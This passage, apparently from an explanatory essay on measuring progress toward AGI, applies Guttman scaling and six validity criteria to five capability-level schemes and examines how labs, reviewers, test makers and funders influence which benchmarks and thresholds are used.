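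The last of the six questions is the easiest to get wrong, because a claim about one system can be falsifiable even if the list of levels behind it is not. If "This model is at level 3" turned out to be false, that wouldn't show that level 3 was a bad idea. To test the list itself, researchers need a prediction that follows from it.

Order is one such prediction. If OpenAI's levels form a single ladder, a system that passes level 4 should also pass levels 1 to 3. The sociologist Louis Guttman devised a way to check this in the 1940s. Suppose testers agree on one test for each of the five levels and give them all to 20 systems, which makes 100 results. They then count how many results would have to change for every system to pass each level up to some point and none after it. Guttman's coefficient is

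1 − (results that don't fit ÷ all results)

If 6 results don't fit, the coefficient is 0.94, and if 25 don't fit, it is 0.75. Guttman's usual threshold was 0.90, so a coefficient of 0.75 would suggest that the levels don't form a single ordered scale. A high coefficient would be weaker evidence than it looks if nearly every system passed level 1 and failed level 5, because those results would fit whether or not the levels formed such a scale.

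The table applies the six criteria to five schemes.

| | DeepMind's 2023 levels | OpenAI's five levels | Hendrycks and colleagues' test | DeepMind's 2026 framework | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined construct | Yes, but "most tasks" is left open | Short labels, with AGI not among them | Yes | Yes | Yes, for one kind of learning |
| Specified tasks | No | No | Examples and pass marks | Requirements for tasks | Yes, 135 games |
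| Collected data | No, only approximate placements | None published | Two models | No, only hypothetical profiles | Many models |
| Human sample | Described but not recruited | "Human-level", with no group named | None for the whole test | Described but not recruited | 458 people, not matched to the population |
| Outside replication | No test to repeat | No test to repeat | Possible in part, but testers may choose different questions | No test yet, though the protocol requires an outside audit | Possible on the 25 public games |
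| Could prove the authors wrong | A system's placement, yes; the levels themselves, hardly | Only the order of the levels | Yes, if a system got full marks and failed at ordinary mental work | Yes, if a system weak in one faculty could still do everything most people can | Yes, and one expectation has already failed |

The entry for DeepMind's 2026 framework comes from Burnell and colleagues' hypothesis that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably be unable to do some real tasks that most people can do. This is a proper prediction, which researchers could test once profiles of real systems exist. ARC Prize wrongly expected that models would still need far more actions than people after learning to win.

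ARC-AGI-3 does best in the table, but it also has the narrowest construct, which makes it easier to define, sample and test. A scheme that does badly here can still be useful, as the OECD's levels were for studying jobs. The criteria are for deciding how far to trust a claim, and a planning document may not need to make one.

### Who decides, and what they stand to gain

AI laboratories have the most influence, because they know the most about their own systems and choose what to publish. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* describes why Tom Cunningham, an economist thanked in the GDPval paper, left the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world" and had to take responsibility for outcomes. OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded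 its economic work. The public evidence doesn't settle who was right. But if a company did hold back unwelcome findings, the overall picture would be too favourable even if every paper it published were accurate.

Laboratories also choose their own targets. OpenAI wants a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and The Decoder reports that the company plans to "define what that means" when the time comes. If a laboratory defines its target only after seeing the result, the result can't prove it wrong. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called self-declared AGI milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking". His criticism is reasonable, although Microsoft also stood to lose from such a declaration at the time.

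Tests could matter more if they are used to limit what companies may build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November 2026 that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each step up. They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 7 means that predicting the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among seven equally likely options.

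Perplexity is easy to calculate and repeat, but it is closely related to training loss, which Dwarkesh Patel called "just a number". Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures a few days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The two companies disagree about construct validity, and any limit would bind them both. Each has a reason to prefer a measure that suits its own models, so outsiders should check Kaplan's objection against evidence that neither company controls.

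Conference reviewers have less at stake in any one result, although some work for AI companies. Patwardhan and colleagues presented GDPval at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, so it has been peer reviewed. Reviewers can notice a missing definition or a bad statistical test, but they can't repeat 2,000 hours of grading. The review by Bean and colleagues showed that they also don't always insist on evidence of validity.

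Test makers want their tests to matter. ARC Prize says on its 2025 contest website that "AGI remains unsolved", and it has some interest in that being true because it designs puzzles to be hard for AI. But it has also published results, including Astra's, that made its test look nearly solved. The interest can also be intellectual. Kevin McGrew helped to develop the theory of intelligence behind Hendrycks and colleagues' test, so he isn't the ideal person to judge whether the theory applies to machines, even if few people understand it better.

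Funders affect which tests exist. Google DeepMind's $200,000 contest paid for tests of five faculties that DeepMind had chosen, and those tests might be used to rate DeepMind's own models. FrontierMath was a more awkward case. OpenAI had announced a record score on the benchmark before Epoch AI acknowledged, in January 2025, that OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems and that it was withholding a separate set from OpenAI as a check.

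Prizes can also encourage openness. ARC Prize requires winning entries to be open source, and Chollet and colleagues describe all the winning scores and papers from 2025 as reproducible. Faisal reports that in the 2026 contest, a first round of ARC-AGI-3 prizes worth $37,500 went to the best open-source entries by the end of June. The winner was "The Duck", a small language model from Tufa Labs that plays the games by writing and running Python programs. Anyone who doubts its score can download it and test it on the public games.
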